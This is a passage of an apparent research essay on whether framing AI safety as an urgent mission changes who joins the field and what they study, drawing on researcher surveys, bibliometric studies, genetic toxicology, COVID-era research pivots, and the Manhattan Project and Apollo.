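Of those who felt positive about defence projects, 40 percent said that a growing threat from America's adversaries would make them more willing to take part, compared with 9 percent of those who felt negative. In both groups, the most commonly chosen reason was a global benefit, such as humanitarian relief. If the same holds for safety recruiting, the race frame will mostly increase motivation among people who already like it.

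Only 4 percent of the people Aiken and colleagues contacted took part, so their participants may be unusual. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern among researchers in many countries. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to if their employer decided to work on such weapons. Saying this is easier than doing it, but AI researchers have good outside offers, so the threat is more believable from them than from most employees.

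### What people say about their motives

The way a survey asks about motives can affect which ones AI professionals appear to have. Aiken and colleagues asked AI professionals for the most convincing reason to work on a defence project. When people answered in their own words, about 65 percent mentioned doing good, and 40 percent mentioned research opportunities or funding. When they were given a list and asked which benefits they personally found compelling, the most popular choice was interesting problems. The questions weren't identical, and the list offered civic duty but apparently no general option for doing good. Still, a researcher could use either set of answers selectively to argue that these professionals are mainly motivated by idealism or by interesting problems.

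Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on their personalities, moral values and views of the field, and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. As a group, the respondents valued compassion highly and tradition very little, and they were more prone to negative emotions than the general population. Berg and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity may be part of what draws people to AI safety. But they didn't ask respondents why they had joined the field, and thinking about catastrophe at work could just as well have made them more anxious.

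The sample probably over-represents people who like the mission frame. Berg and colleagues recruited almost all respondents through a LessWrong post and offered a $40 donation to an AI safety organisation for each eligible response. An engineer who works on model reliability and has never visited the forum would have been unlikely to take part.

Even these researchers misjudged their colleagues' views. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did. They also predicted that the community would see alignment and capabilities research as incompatible, but most of its members disagreed with that view. A newcomer who asks researchers what the field believes may therefore hear a more urgent and uncompromising account than if she asked each of them privately for their own view. This gives some support to Ahmed's description of a community that reproduces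 its own urgency.

Berg and colleagues also found that alignment researchers were most enthusiastic about testing models and working out how they function, and least enthusiastic about theory. They suspect that people prefer research where they can make visible, measurable and prestigious progress. That motive would be ordinary among scientists, despite this group's unusual mission, but respondents did not report it themselves. Coefficient Giving's surveys come a little closer to explaining careers because they asked which people and programmes had influenced respondents, though knowing what influenced someone does not establish their motive.

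### From message to career

No study appears to have given AI researchers different accounts of the field and then recorded who changed jobs or topics. Gates's interviews come closest because they include a follow-up, but everyone heard the same arguments. Other evidence covers only what people intended to do. In *Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field Building Insights*, 61 people answered a question about their plans after an AI safety course, and the great majority intended to look for a job, internship or fellowship. Some had presumably intended to do that before they enrolled.

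Researchers publish their work, so an experimenter could later check what they had worked on without relying on their memories. Suppose that 2 percent of machine-learning authors would normally publish their first safety paper within two years, and that reading one account of the field would raise this to 4 percent. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,140 readers for each account. At Field's response rate, recruiting enough readers for two accounts would take about 23,000 invitations.

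Conference organisers could probably reach enough people more easily. They could advertise the same safety workshop to half of their authors as a way to prevent catastrophe and to the other half as a way to build more reliable systems. Attendance would show within days which description attracted more people, and who came. Two years later, the organisers could check which of those contacted were publishing on safety.

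## Whether framing changes which problems are studied

People who propose a new purpose for a field usually ask for money at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether researchers changed subject because of the purpose or the grants. The order of events can help, because if research was already growing before anyone proposed the new purpose, something else must have started the growth. Genetic toxicology, which studies how chemicals and radiation damage genes, is a well-documented case.

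### Mutagens as an environmental danger

In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson of the University of Edinburgh discovered that mustard gas causes mutations, which are lasting changes in genes. Over the next two decades geneticists used such chemicals, called mutagens, to study what a gene did by changing it and seeing how the organism differed.

In the late 1960s a small group of geneticists began to warn that medicines, cosmetics, pesticides and food preservatives might contain mutagens. Standard safety tests didn't look for genetic damage, which could pass to later generations if it occurred in eggs or sperm. The geneticist James Crow called this a "genetic emergency".

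In *Chemical Consequences*, Frickel (2004) describes the campaign that followed as a social movement of scientists. Their new Environmental Mutagen Society had 87 members in June 1969 and 452 a year later. Its members came from more than thirty disciplines and departments. The founders deliberately included scientists from industry, who might otherwise have organised against them, and companies sponsored the society's second annual conference. Members also ran workshops to teach company and government scientists how to test for mutagens.

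The new purpose changed the research question. Geneticists who had studied what particular genes did began asking which of the thousands of chemicals in use damaged genes, and they needed quick, cheap tests to find out. In the best-known test, the Ames test, a technician puts bacteria that can't make an essential nutrient on a plate that contains almost none of it. Only bacteria that mutate and regain the ability can grow into visible colonies. If a plate with the chemical being tested has many more colonies than a plate without it, the chemical probably causes mutations. By 1976 scientists had developed dozens of tests, launched four journals and founded eight more societies in North America, Europe and Asia.

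### What money and law contributed

The campaign coincided with changes in American government and science.

| Year | The campaign | Money, institutions and law |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Alexander Hollaender of Oak Ridge National Laboratory promotes the subject in Europe | The government is expanding research on environmental health |
| 1968 | Geneticists hold two planning meetings, and papers on chemical mutagens start to rise steeply | Federal support for basic research starts to fall |
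| 1969 | Geneticists found the Environmental Mutagen Society | The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences becomes a full institute |
| 1970 | Members start training company and government scientists | Two committees of the National Research Council support the campaign |
| 1971 | Members testify to the Senate | Congress begins to consider a bill on toxic substances |
| 1976 | The society has counterparts on three continents | Congress passes the Toxic Substances Control Act |

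The number of papers on chemical mutagens began to rise steeply the year before the society was founded. Experiments take time to finish and publish, so some of this work must have started before the campaign was properly under way.

Hollaender had reasons besides protecting future generations. In his report on the 1967 tour, he wrote that the subject "could very well become a kind of focal point" for cooperation with government agencies. Federal support for basic research fell by 10 percent in real terms between 1968 and 1971, which gave Oak Ridge's geneticists a reason to look for work with more immediate benefits. A sceptic could say that they moved into environmental health because it had funding, and adopted a purpose that suited the work.

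The earlier history of the warning supports the sceptic. Individual scientists warned of the same danger in the 1950s and early 1960s, but their colleagues, administrators and foundations mostly ignored or resisted them. Frickel concludes that most of the theory and techniques existed well before 1969, but the organisations did not. Much the same message therefore succeeded only once researchers had more places to do the work. The comparison isn't perfect, because public worry about pollution had also grown, helped by Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* in 1962.

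But an institute could have spent its environmental health money on smog and lung disease instead of mutagens. The campaigners also created some of the demand for their own work. Samuel Epstein, a founding member of the society, helped draft the first version of the toxic substances bill in 1970. The Act that Congress passed included genetic damage in its testing requirements for new chemicals, so companies needed the results whether or not their staff cared about future generations. As with cancer research, the frame may have most affected the people who controlled money and wrote laws.

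Frickel later told Muehlhauser that new research fields may come in waves, as protests do, and pointed to the programmes in subjects such as women's studies that American universities created in the 1970s. Genetic toxicology may also owe part of its success to starting at a favourable time.

### When the purpose changed

The campaigners first emphasised the danger to the genes of future generations. In *Chemical consequences*, a review of Frickel's book, Allen (2005) notes that symposia and testimony on this danger gradually became less frequent and that cancer became the more common concern. Many chemicals that cause tumours do so by damaging DNA, so researchers could keep the same tests, but the shift to cancer changed what counted as a good test.

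Suppose that 50 out of 100 chemicals cause cancer in rodents. Of those 50, 35 damage genes, and so do 10 of the chemicals that don't cause cancer. A perfect test for genetic damage identifies exactly those 45. If researchers use it to predict cancer, it misses 15 chemicals that cause cancer and wrongly flags 10 that don't.

Genetic toxicologists had a similar disappointment. In *Shelby, Michael (2004)*, Shostack asked Michael Shelby, a geneticist with about 25 years in the field, why interest had declined. Shelby said that the tests never predicted the results of two-year rodent studies as well as people had hoped. After 15 or 20 years of looking for the best combination, researchers at his institute settled on two or three tests and paid contractors to run them. The institute also stopped funding a registry of research on mutagens.

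This is one insider's memory of one institute, but it suggests that a decline in research isn't always a sign of failure. Shelby thought the subject had become part of ordinary toxicology. If AI safety succeeded in the same way, contractors might routinely test every new model while researchers published less about how to test them.

### Changing subject in an emergency

When COVID-19 became an urgent problem in 2020, scientists from many fields began to write about it. *The pivot penalty in research* (Ryan Hill, Carolyn Stein and four co-authors, 2025) examines how such moves affect the number of citations a paper receives. It measures how far a researcher moved by comparing the journals she cited in a new paper with those she had cited in earlier ones. Papers that stayed closest to a researcher's previous work had about a 7 percent chance of being among the most-cited 5 percent in their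 field and year, compared with about 2 percent for papers that moved furthest.

People may change subject because their old work is going badly, which would make the change look more harmful to their work than it is. The pandemic partly removes this problem because it also attracted scientists whose work was going well. Papers on COVID-19 were cited unusually often, but those by researchers who had moved far from their earlier subject still did worse than those by researchers who had moved only a little. Citations are an imperfect measure here because a paper can help a hospital without being cited much by other scientists.

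The COVID-19 pandemic shows that an emergency can redirect science quickly, but researchers can't use it to isolate the effect of framing. The virus, the mission of fighting it and the emergency grants arrived almost together, and many universities closed their laboratories to nearly everyone except people working on COVID-19. A biologist might have switched to save lives, to win a grant or to regain access to her laboratory.

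The pivot penalty is another reason for AI safety recruiters to follow Gates's advice and offer people work close to what they already do. A programmer who trains models to write code doesn't have to move far to study how they cheat on coding tasks. A physicist who moves to AI safety because she fears extinction may be more devoted but have much more to learn.

### Safety, ethics and their collaborators

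AI safety and AI ethics researchers both want to prevent harm, but they usually describe that harm differently. If this difference leads them to study different problems, the two groups should also work with different people.

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured this separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed based on its terms, and each author based on their papers.

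Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people with the same label. The share was lower for safety researchers (73.5 percent) and ethics researchers (68.2 percent). The overall figure presumably includes many collaborations between people with the mixed label, who made up 51 percent of these authors, so the field is less divided than that figure suggests.

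The labels also exaggerate the separation. If two students have written only two papers, both together, they must receive the same label whatever the papers are about, because the label is based on those papers. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling removes this built-in similarity, so the comparison can't correct for it. It would be better to label people by their early papers and then see whom they work with later.

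The study also found that the 5 percent of authors with the most connections lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. Most of this concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, since the figure was still 86.4 percent with shuffled labels. There is better evidence that short chains between the two fields are less common than expected, since 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling.

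The data start in 2020, when people already used the names "AI safety" and "AI ethics", so they can't show whether describing the work differently separated the two groups. Roytburg and Miller point out that safety and ethics researchers also have different departments, conferences and funders. A computer scientist and a sociologist who would agree about which harms matter may never work together because they have never met.

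The number of people who count as safety researchers also depends on the frame. Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro compared their classification with Roytburg and Miller's in *Whose Safety?*. They matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research, and placed only 27 percent of them in that category. They put most of the others under reliability or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro had deliberately chosen a narrow definition, based on the dangers that AI companies emphasise, such as misuse and loss of control. Someone who studies why models fail on unusual images could therefore count as a safety researcher under one classification but not the other.

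### Company frameworks and the tests researchers build

Many AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and what the company will do if a model has them. The lists usually include help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva and Oduro say that these frameworks determine which evaluations (tests of what a model can do) people build, and that the evaluations influence which research gets funded and published. They note that most frameworks have no threshold for racial discrimination (NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions), which could discourage tests for it.

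The argument is plausible, since a company that promises to act when a model can help make a weapon needs a way to test for that ability. But Silva and Oduro didn't test the argument. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts, and didn't check which evaluations came before or after a framework.

Some of their results suggest that company frameworks do not strongly influence conference research. Only 28 of their 2,182 safety papers were mainly about dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk, scheming, or controlling models that might resist their developers. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and training models to behave as intended together made up 72 percent. If the frameworks directed academic research, there should be more papers on the dangers they list.

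The frameworks might still direct work inside companies, which often publish evaluations in their own reports. Silva and Oduro excluded those reports, along with workshop papers, journal articles and papers that had not been peer reviewed. The first major company framework appeared in September 2023, shortly before the jump in safety papers in 2024, but the sudden fame of language models could also explain the jump.

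A change OpenAI made in April 2025 could allow a better test. It stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability under its framework, while other organisations continued to study it. An investigator could count the persuasion tests that OpenAI and similar companies ran before and after the change. If OpenAI ran fewer afterwards and the others didn't, that would be fairly good evidence that the framework mattered. But OpenAI might have lost interest in persuasion before it changed the framework, so the investigator would also need to know when it planned each test.

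*Whose Safety?* gives good evidence that safety and ethics researchers write about harm differently. Only 11 percent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts, and no safety abstract named Black communities. Some difference was inevitable because Silva and Oduro defined the fields in a way that assigns most work on social bias to ethics. To partly address this, they also recorded the words each abstract used for racial harm. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety.

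### Short deadlines and slow projects

People who expect very powerful AI soon have a reason to avoid slow research. Suppose a researcher can either spend five years on one project worth 20 units of good or do five one-year projects worth 2 units each. Suppose also that any project she finishes after powerful AI arrives is worth nothing, and that she thinks its chance of arriving is the same every year.

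If she thinks there is an even chance that it arrives within 20 years, the slow project is worth about 16.8 units on average and the quick ones 9. If she thinks the even chance is within two years, the slow project is worth 3.5 and the quick ones 4. She should switch to quick projects once she puts the even chance within about 2.3 years. But if the finished slow project would be worth only 12 units, she should switch at about eight years. People with the same timeline can therefore reasonably disagree about slow research because they differ on how much better its results would be.

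A slow project may also still be useful when powerful AI arrives, if AI systems can finish it. That would make it a better choice than the example implies.

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal agents would reason and pursue goals, is an obvious place to look for an effect of framing because it usually takes a long time to produce practical results. In Silva and Oduro's data, its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 percent in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. The field grew so fast that these shares correspond to about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025. The share fell because newcomers chose other subjects, and there is no sign that theorists left in large numbers.

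Short timelines may have influenced their choice, but so might the arrival of language models that anyone could experiment on. Wentworth would add that people avoid hard theory because they get stuck. To test the effect of timelines, someone could survey new researchers about when they expect powerful AI, then check several years later whether those with shorter timelines had chosen faster projects.

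Funders' AI timelines may matter more than researchers' own. A student who expects human-level AI in twenty years can't start a five-year project if her funder expects it in three. Berg and colleagues found that the alignment researchers they surveyed overestimated how many of their peers expected human-level AI within five years. Some people may therefore avoid slow projects because they wrongly think nobody would support the work.

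The evidence that short timelines reduce formal publication is mostly anecdotal, and most of the reasons that safety researchers gave David Krueger for not publishing had little to do with urgency. The near absence of research on scheming and control from conferences fits the idea that people working on urgent problems publish elsewhere. But company secrecy could also explain this, and so could the speed at which models change, because an evaluation of a model loses much of its interest when the developer replaces that model before reviewers have finished.

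### The growth of interpretability

Silva and Oduro's figures imply that the number of papers on interpretability and related subjects grew from about 19 in 2020 to about 417 in 2025. Safety papers as a whole grew even faster, so their share fell from 56 to 33 percent. Some critics think researchers chose interpretability because Anthropic's leaders and their associates believed in it, but an explanation of its growth mostly has to explain why safety research in general grew.

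Interpretability was also already prominent at these conferences in 2020, the year before Anthropic was founded, so its leaders' influence at the company can't explain that year's share. However, that share comes from only 34 safety papers, and some of Anthropic's founders had worked on interpretability at earlier employers.

Someone who worries about catastrophe might choose interpretability so that testers can examine a model's internal workings instead of trusting answers that could be deceptive. Someone without that worry might simply want to know how neural networks work. Only 2 percent of interpretability abstracts in *Whose Safety?* mention harm to people, which suggests that many authors didn't need a mission to justify the work to reviewers, though they may have had one.

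The effect of funding is harder to separate from that of belief because people who believe in a subject fund it. Companies and donors paid for interpretability teams and fellowships, and their staff released tools that made further research easier. A student could examine a small public model without the computing power a company needs to train a large one. In 2022, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised many MATS fellows, published a list of 200 open problems, which gave newcomers doable work and reasons to care about it.

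One subject can grow faster than another because its supervisors train new supervisors more quickly, without anyone changing their mind about which subject matters more. Suppose two subjects start with four supervisors each. In the first, each supervisor trains one new supervisor every two years. In the second, where projects take longer, each trains one every four years. If nobody leaves, the first subject has 64 supervisors after eight years and the second has 16. A student who then chooses a supervisor at random is four times as likely to enter the first subject, even if she thinks both are equally important.

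A fellowship could test the influence of supervisors by finding applicants who are equally willing to work on two subjects and randomly assigning each a supervisor in one of them. If most were still working on the assigned subject three years later, the supply of supervisors would explain much of what people choose to study. If many had moved to the subject they originally rated as more important, their beliefs about importance would seem to matter more. The fellowship should give both groups similar grants, so that any difference doesn't come from money.

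### From safety to security in Britain

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new team to study criminal misuse. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

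He had a point, because the institute was already testing models for cyber and chemical risks in 2024. The government may have just wanted a tougher-sounding name for existing work. Research on how to align AI with human intentions also continued. Later in 2025 the institute announced a £15 million international fund for alignment research, and its staff published *Lessons from a Chimp*, the critique of research on AI scheming. Neither the fund nor the paper fits a narrow idea of security as protection from criminals and hostile states.

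Nobody appears to have systematically compared the institute's publications before and after the change. A researcher could have people classify its papers by subject without seeing the dates, then make the same comparison for Japan's AI Safety Institute, which kept its name. The researcher would have to allow for a delay, since papers from spring 2025 describe work that began under the old name. The new criminal misuse team would complicate the test, because new staff, money and instructions could have changed the research even without the new name.

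The government's statement about bias might have had more effect than the word "security". Someone who wanted to study discrimination could reasonably have decided to apply elsewhere. Any such effect would appear in job applications sooner than in published papers.

### Priorities on paper and in practice

Events can change priorities without anyone reframing the field. In May 2026, scientists, AI developers and officials met in Singapore to update a list of research priorities from the previous year. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The 2025 list had covered assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. In 2026 they made society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse a separate category, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

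They also presented work on AI agents as a way to get more businesses to use agents, and work on biological risk as a way to prevent pandemics. Varying the reasons in this way should help the list appeal to governments that disagree about extinction. The participants hoped the list would guide funders, but it provides no funding itself. To find out whether it changed anything, someone would need to check whether grants and papers moved towards the new priorities faster than before.

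Experts can agree that a subject deserves more research without doing that research. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about studies with human participants, such as tests of whether people become worse at a task after relying on AI. In every discipline they compared, researchers wanted to do more of this work than they were doing.

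Survey respondents rated how much various obstacles had affected them, from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, and doubts about whether the research was useful or robust 1.2. One interviewee had designed an experiment that would have cost about $300,000 but couldn't run it after losing a grant. Another estimated that computational work cost less than $1,000 per paper. These answers support the view that resources limit problem choice more than beliefs do. But people may find it easier to blame a lack of time than to admit that they would rather do something else, and those who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in human research than most.

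Beliefs about risk still made some difference. Bo and colleagues described four dangers, including human extinction, and asked participants how useful different methods would be for studying each. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, rated human studies 0.74 points above other methods. This preference was 0.33 points weaker for future dangers than for current ones, and 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers. A mission frame that draws attention to a distant catastrophe could make people less interested in studying users. That may be reasonable, since human extinction can't be studied in a trial. With only four scenarios, the difference between current and future dangers could also come from something other than timing.

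Supervisors influenced some interviewees more directly. Several described advisers or institutions that discouraged human research or didn't see its value. One doctoral student, whose adviser wanted better benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in" the questions the student thought important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

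## Motivation in the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Strategic Defense Initiative

In the 1940s, 1960s and 1980s, the American government asked scientists to help build an atomic bomb, land people on the moon and develop a shield against nuclear missiles. It gave each project a clear purpose and a large budget. Each purpose weakened while people were still at work, which makes these projects useful for judging how much a purpose matters. If the purpose kept people working, some of them should have left or changed subject when it weakened.

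### Recruiting against a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Nazi Germany. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that the colleagues they had left behind would turn it into a weapon. Glenn Seaborg, who helped discover plutonium, told the Academy of Achievement that it was terrifying to think they were "losing the race with Adolf Hitler". Harold Agnew, a junior member of Enrico Fermi's team, recalled in the San Diego Reader's *Scientists look back on the bomb 40 years later* that the team always worried that the Germans were ahead.

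This fear led people to join who would ordinarily have refused to build weapons. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, quoted in Miller's blog post *Leaving Manhatten Project* (2005), explained that he joined because he had convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never intended anyone to use it. Robert Wilson, who became head of the research division at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had been a pacifist. As a student he believed that the war would only make arms manufacturers rich, according to an abstract of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Conscience of a Physicist* (1970).

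Rotblat and Wilson are good evidence that a race can attract people whom an ordinary job advertisement would not. But people who shared the purpose did not all choose the same project. Isidor Rabi, a physicist developing radar, also wanted to defeat Germany, and for that reason refused to become associate director at Los Alamos. He thought the bomb was a long shot, whereas the Allies might lose the war without enough radar. Some of his colleagues thought it was crazy to take people off radar to work on the bomb. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain fission and had fled Germany, refused to work on a bomb at all.

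Practical matters also influenced who joined. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, Wilson says that his project at Princeton was closing down when J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, came to recruit him. Oppenheimer recruited the whole group of about twenty people. Many later recruits joined without a detailed account of the bomb because security rules prevented recruiters from giving one. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam noticed that younger colleagues at the University of Wisconsin were disappearing. They had joined because there was a war on and someone they trusted had asked them. When Ulam borrowed a library book on New Mexico before his own move, he found their names on the list of previous borrowers.

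### Conditions the physicists insisted on

Some physicists who agreed with the purpose of the Manhattan Project still objected to some of the proposed working conditions. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the project, planned to commission the senior scientists at Los Alamos as army officers. Oppenheimer liked the idea and took the medical examination. Rabi and another radar physicist, Robert Bacher, threatened to refuse any involvement with the laboratory if it adopted military ranks, because they thought ranks would prevent junior scientists from criticising their superiors.

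*Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) describes how Oppenheimer then warned Washington that many other physicists would back out too. Groves gave way, and Los Alamos became a civilian laboratory. Bacher's letter of acceptance included his resignation, which would take effect on the day the army took over. Even in wartime, a few people with scarce skills could change how the project treated its scientists by refusing to join while it still had no staff.

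Thorpe and Shapin use this episode to question the usual view that Oppenheimer was a born leader whose personality made Los Alamos work. Hardly anyone expected him to succeed. He first guessed that the job might take six scientists plus support staff, and he lost his temper when Wilson and a colleague complained about the lack of planning. His colleagues needed someone to defend open discussion against the army, so they taught him to do it and came to see him as representing that openness. He left deadlines and discipline to his deputies, which preserved his reputation for persuading people instead of ordering them about.

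Their argument gives reason to doubt that an inspiring director can produce the same devotion elsewhere. Much of their evidence comes from physicists, who agreed with Oppenheimer about how to run a laboratory and remembered a project that had succeeded. Seth Neddermeyer, who pioneered one of the two bomb designs, called Oppenheimer an intellectual snob. Rabi wrote more than twenty years later that not everybody had shared the physicists' exaltation.

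### Knowing what the work was for

Groves wanted each person to know only what their job required. This protected secrets and, he thought, made people "stick to their knitting". Oppenheimer fought for a weekly meeting, the Colloquium, where scientists heard what the whole laboratory was doing. Even Groves came to agree that its main value was to morale.

But the Colloquium admitted only people with scientific degrees, which excluded most of the enlisted men who did technical work. By May 1945 these enlisted men made up about half of the laboratory's 2,200 staff. The physicist Richard Feynman supervised some of them, who spent their days running calculations on punched-card machines without knowing why. In a 1975 talk he recalled that Oppenheimer got permission for him to tell them what the numbers were for, and that they then began to work at night and invent better methods. They had taken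 nine months to solve three problems, but after learning the purpose of their work they solved nine in three months.

Feynman's staff went from solving one problem every three months to three a month after they learned the purpose of their work. This ninefold increase is an unusually clear example of a motivation effect, since the people and the pay stayed the same. But Feynman had no comparison group, and his staff were also gaining practice and learning to run several problems at once. They knew nothing about the purpose of the work beforehand, so a safety researcher who already knows why her work matters would presumably gain much less from hearing it again.

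Technical discoveries shaped what people studied more than the project's purpose did. In the summer of 1944, physicists realised that plutonium from the project's reactors gave off too many neutrons for the planned design, which fired one piece of metal into another. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Few people had been working on implosion, but by July 1945 the divisions responsible for it had almost 35 percent of the laboratory's staff. The laboratory could move people so quickly because of the race to build the bomb. Edward Teller still spent much of the war on his own interest, the hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to be ready in time to use.

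### When the German threat disappeared

Rotblat already had doubts when American intelligence learned in late 1944 that the German bomb effort had failed. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then America's ally. When Rotblat heard that Germany had given up, he asked to go home, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

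Almost nobody else left. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's transcript of the 1980 documentary *Day After Trinity* records that the laboratory moved to a six-day week soon after the news about Germany. Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's brother and a physicist at the laboratory, said that "nobody slowed up one little bit" when Germany surrendered in May 1945. He thought the machinery had trapped them and that they were anxious to see the bomb work. Wilson said in the same film that he couldn't understand why he had not walked away, and compared himself and his colleagues to automatons.

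Wilson also said he knew of nobody who had left, though he allowed that someone might have. Rotblat's account explains how Wilson could have missed such a departure. Security officers had a file accusing Rotblat of spying, and although he quickly showed that the main charges were invented, they let him leave only on condition that he didn't discuss his reasons. So he told people he was worried about his wife in Poland. Any other scientist who left on principle might have had to give a similar excuse. The record therefore probably understates how many people acted on their doubts, but there can't have been a mass departure, because the laboratory kept growing.

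Some of those who stayed did discuss whether to stop. Wilson called a meeting on "the impact of the gadget" ("gadget" was the staff's word for the bomb), although Oppenheimer warned him that he could get into trouble with security. Oppenheimer came anyway and dominated the discussion. He argued that the countries about to found the United Nations should know that such a weapon existed. Everyone agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it, which gave them a new reason to continue the work.

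Wilson later called this reason a rationalisation, and the dates support that view. Delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first test, and the work continued. His memory of the meeting is less reliable. In the film, he described it after speaking of the German surrender and said between 30 and 50 people attended. In the Nuclear Museum interview, he dated it between January and April and remembered about twenty people. The date matters because a meeting in January would show that some scientists questioned the project well before Germany surrendered.

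### Momentum, curiosity and Japan

Participants often say that momentum and technical interest replaced the original purpose, and Rotblat's account gives this some support. When he asked colleagues why they had stayed, they most often cited scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He considered all these people a minority with a conscience and believed that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

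That last judgement is harsh, and it comes from the only man known to have left on principle. Japan was also a better reason to continue than the stories of machinery and automatons suggest. The war in the Pacific was killing people every week, and many Americans expected an invasion of Japan to kill far more. Someone who had joined to defend her country still had that reason to work after Germany surrendered. Most people at the laboratory may also have learned that the German bomb project had failed much later than Rotblat did, since Wilson says he learned of it at the end of the war.

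Many staff could not simply resign. Half were enlisted men under military orders, and Oppenheimer had asked the civilians to come for the duration of the war. When Japan surrendered, many of the civilians returned to their universities with relief, although bomb physics was as interesting as before. If curiosity had fully replaced the war as their reason for being there, we would expect more to have stayed.

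Curiosity can also be strong enough to keep people on a project without being strong enough to make them join. Suppose that each month at Los Alamos reduces a physicist's happiness by 1 unit, and that she values beating Germany to the bomb at 40 units and finding out whether it works at 5. In April 1943, with 27 months to go before the test, curiosity alone wouldn't persuade her to join. Nor would it keep her there in December 1944, when Rotblat left and seven months remained. By May 1945, with Germany defeated and about two months left, it would be enough to make her stay. So the fact that few people left late in the project doesn't show that the German threat was unimportant when they joined.

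The comparison with Chicago is better evidence for momentum. Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory there had joined the same race, but they had finished most of their part by 1945 and had time to think. The Franck Report, written by a committee that included Seaborg, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. In July, the laboratory's managers asked 150 of its scientists how to use the bomb. Fifteen percent chose the most militarily effective use, while 46 percent preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by a chance to surrender. The two laboratories employed different people, so workload may not explain the whole difference, but a workload effect fits Wilson's memory that Los Alamos was too busy to think.

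The purpose had more influence on what people did after the war than on whether they left before the project ended. Rotblat moved into medical physics because he wanted to choose how others used his work. Wilson says in the second half of the film, transcribed in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The Day after Trinity*, that he gave up his security clearance and did no more work on nuclear weapons. Others formed groups that merged into the Federation of American Scientists and campaigned for international control of nuclear energy, according to Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*.

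### Putting people on the moon

President John F. Kennedy proposed a moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in space. He gave NASA, the American space agency, until the end of the decade. In public he spoke of exploration and knowledge as well as the contest with the Soviets. But in November 1962 he privately told James Webb, who ran NASA, that he was "not that interested in space" and that the agency should tie everything it did to reaching the moon before the Russians.

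The management researcher Andrew Carton told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he had looked through records from the 1960s and found NASA employees, including secretaries, making remarks similar to the janitor's in a well-known story. In that story, which almost certainly never happened, Kennedy asks a janitor at NASA what he is doing, and the janitor replies that he is helping to put a man on the moon.

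Carton (2018), in *I'm Not Mopping the Floors, I'm Putting a Man on the Moon*, tries to explain why. Grand purposes inspire people because they are broad and timeless, but this also makes it hard to see how daily work contributes to them. An electrician can't easily tell whether wiring a panel has advanced science. Carton argues that Kennedy and NASA's leaders solved this problem by first reducing the agency's several broad aims to one, advancing science, and making a moon landing the concrete goal that stood for it. They then divided that goal into steps. Mercury would put one astronaut in orbit, Gemini would practise docking two spacecraft, and Apollo would land on the moon. The electrician could now see which spacecraft her panel was for and which step that spacecraft served.

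Carton's study of NASA suggests that a safety institute should spend less time repeating that AI could end civilisation and more time showing how each experiment contributes to a particular safeguard. In this respect, the mission and engineering frames depend on each other. But Carton based the theory on one famous success, and testing it would require comparing NASA with agencies that failed even though their leaders spoke in the same way. The surviving evidence also probably overrepresents the employees who felt most strongly about the moon, because they were the most likely to say something that a historian would later find.

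NASA's early recruitment gives some support to sceptics of framing. In 1959 Canada cancelled the Avro Arrow, an advanced fighter aircraft, and put thousands of people out of work. About thirty of its engineers went to NASA and became important in Mercury, Gemini and Apollo. They needed jobs, and NASA needed people who could design fast aircraft. They joined two years before Kennedy announced the goal of landing on the moon, so that goal wasn't why they joined, though it may have made them work harder later.

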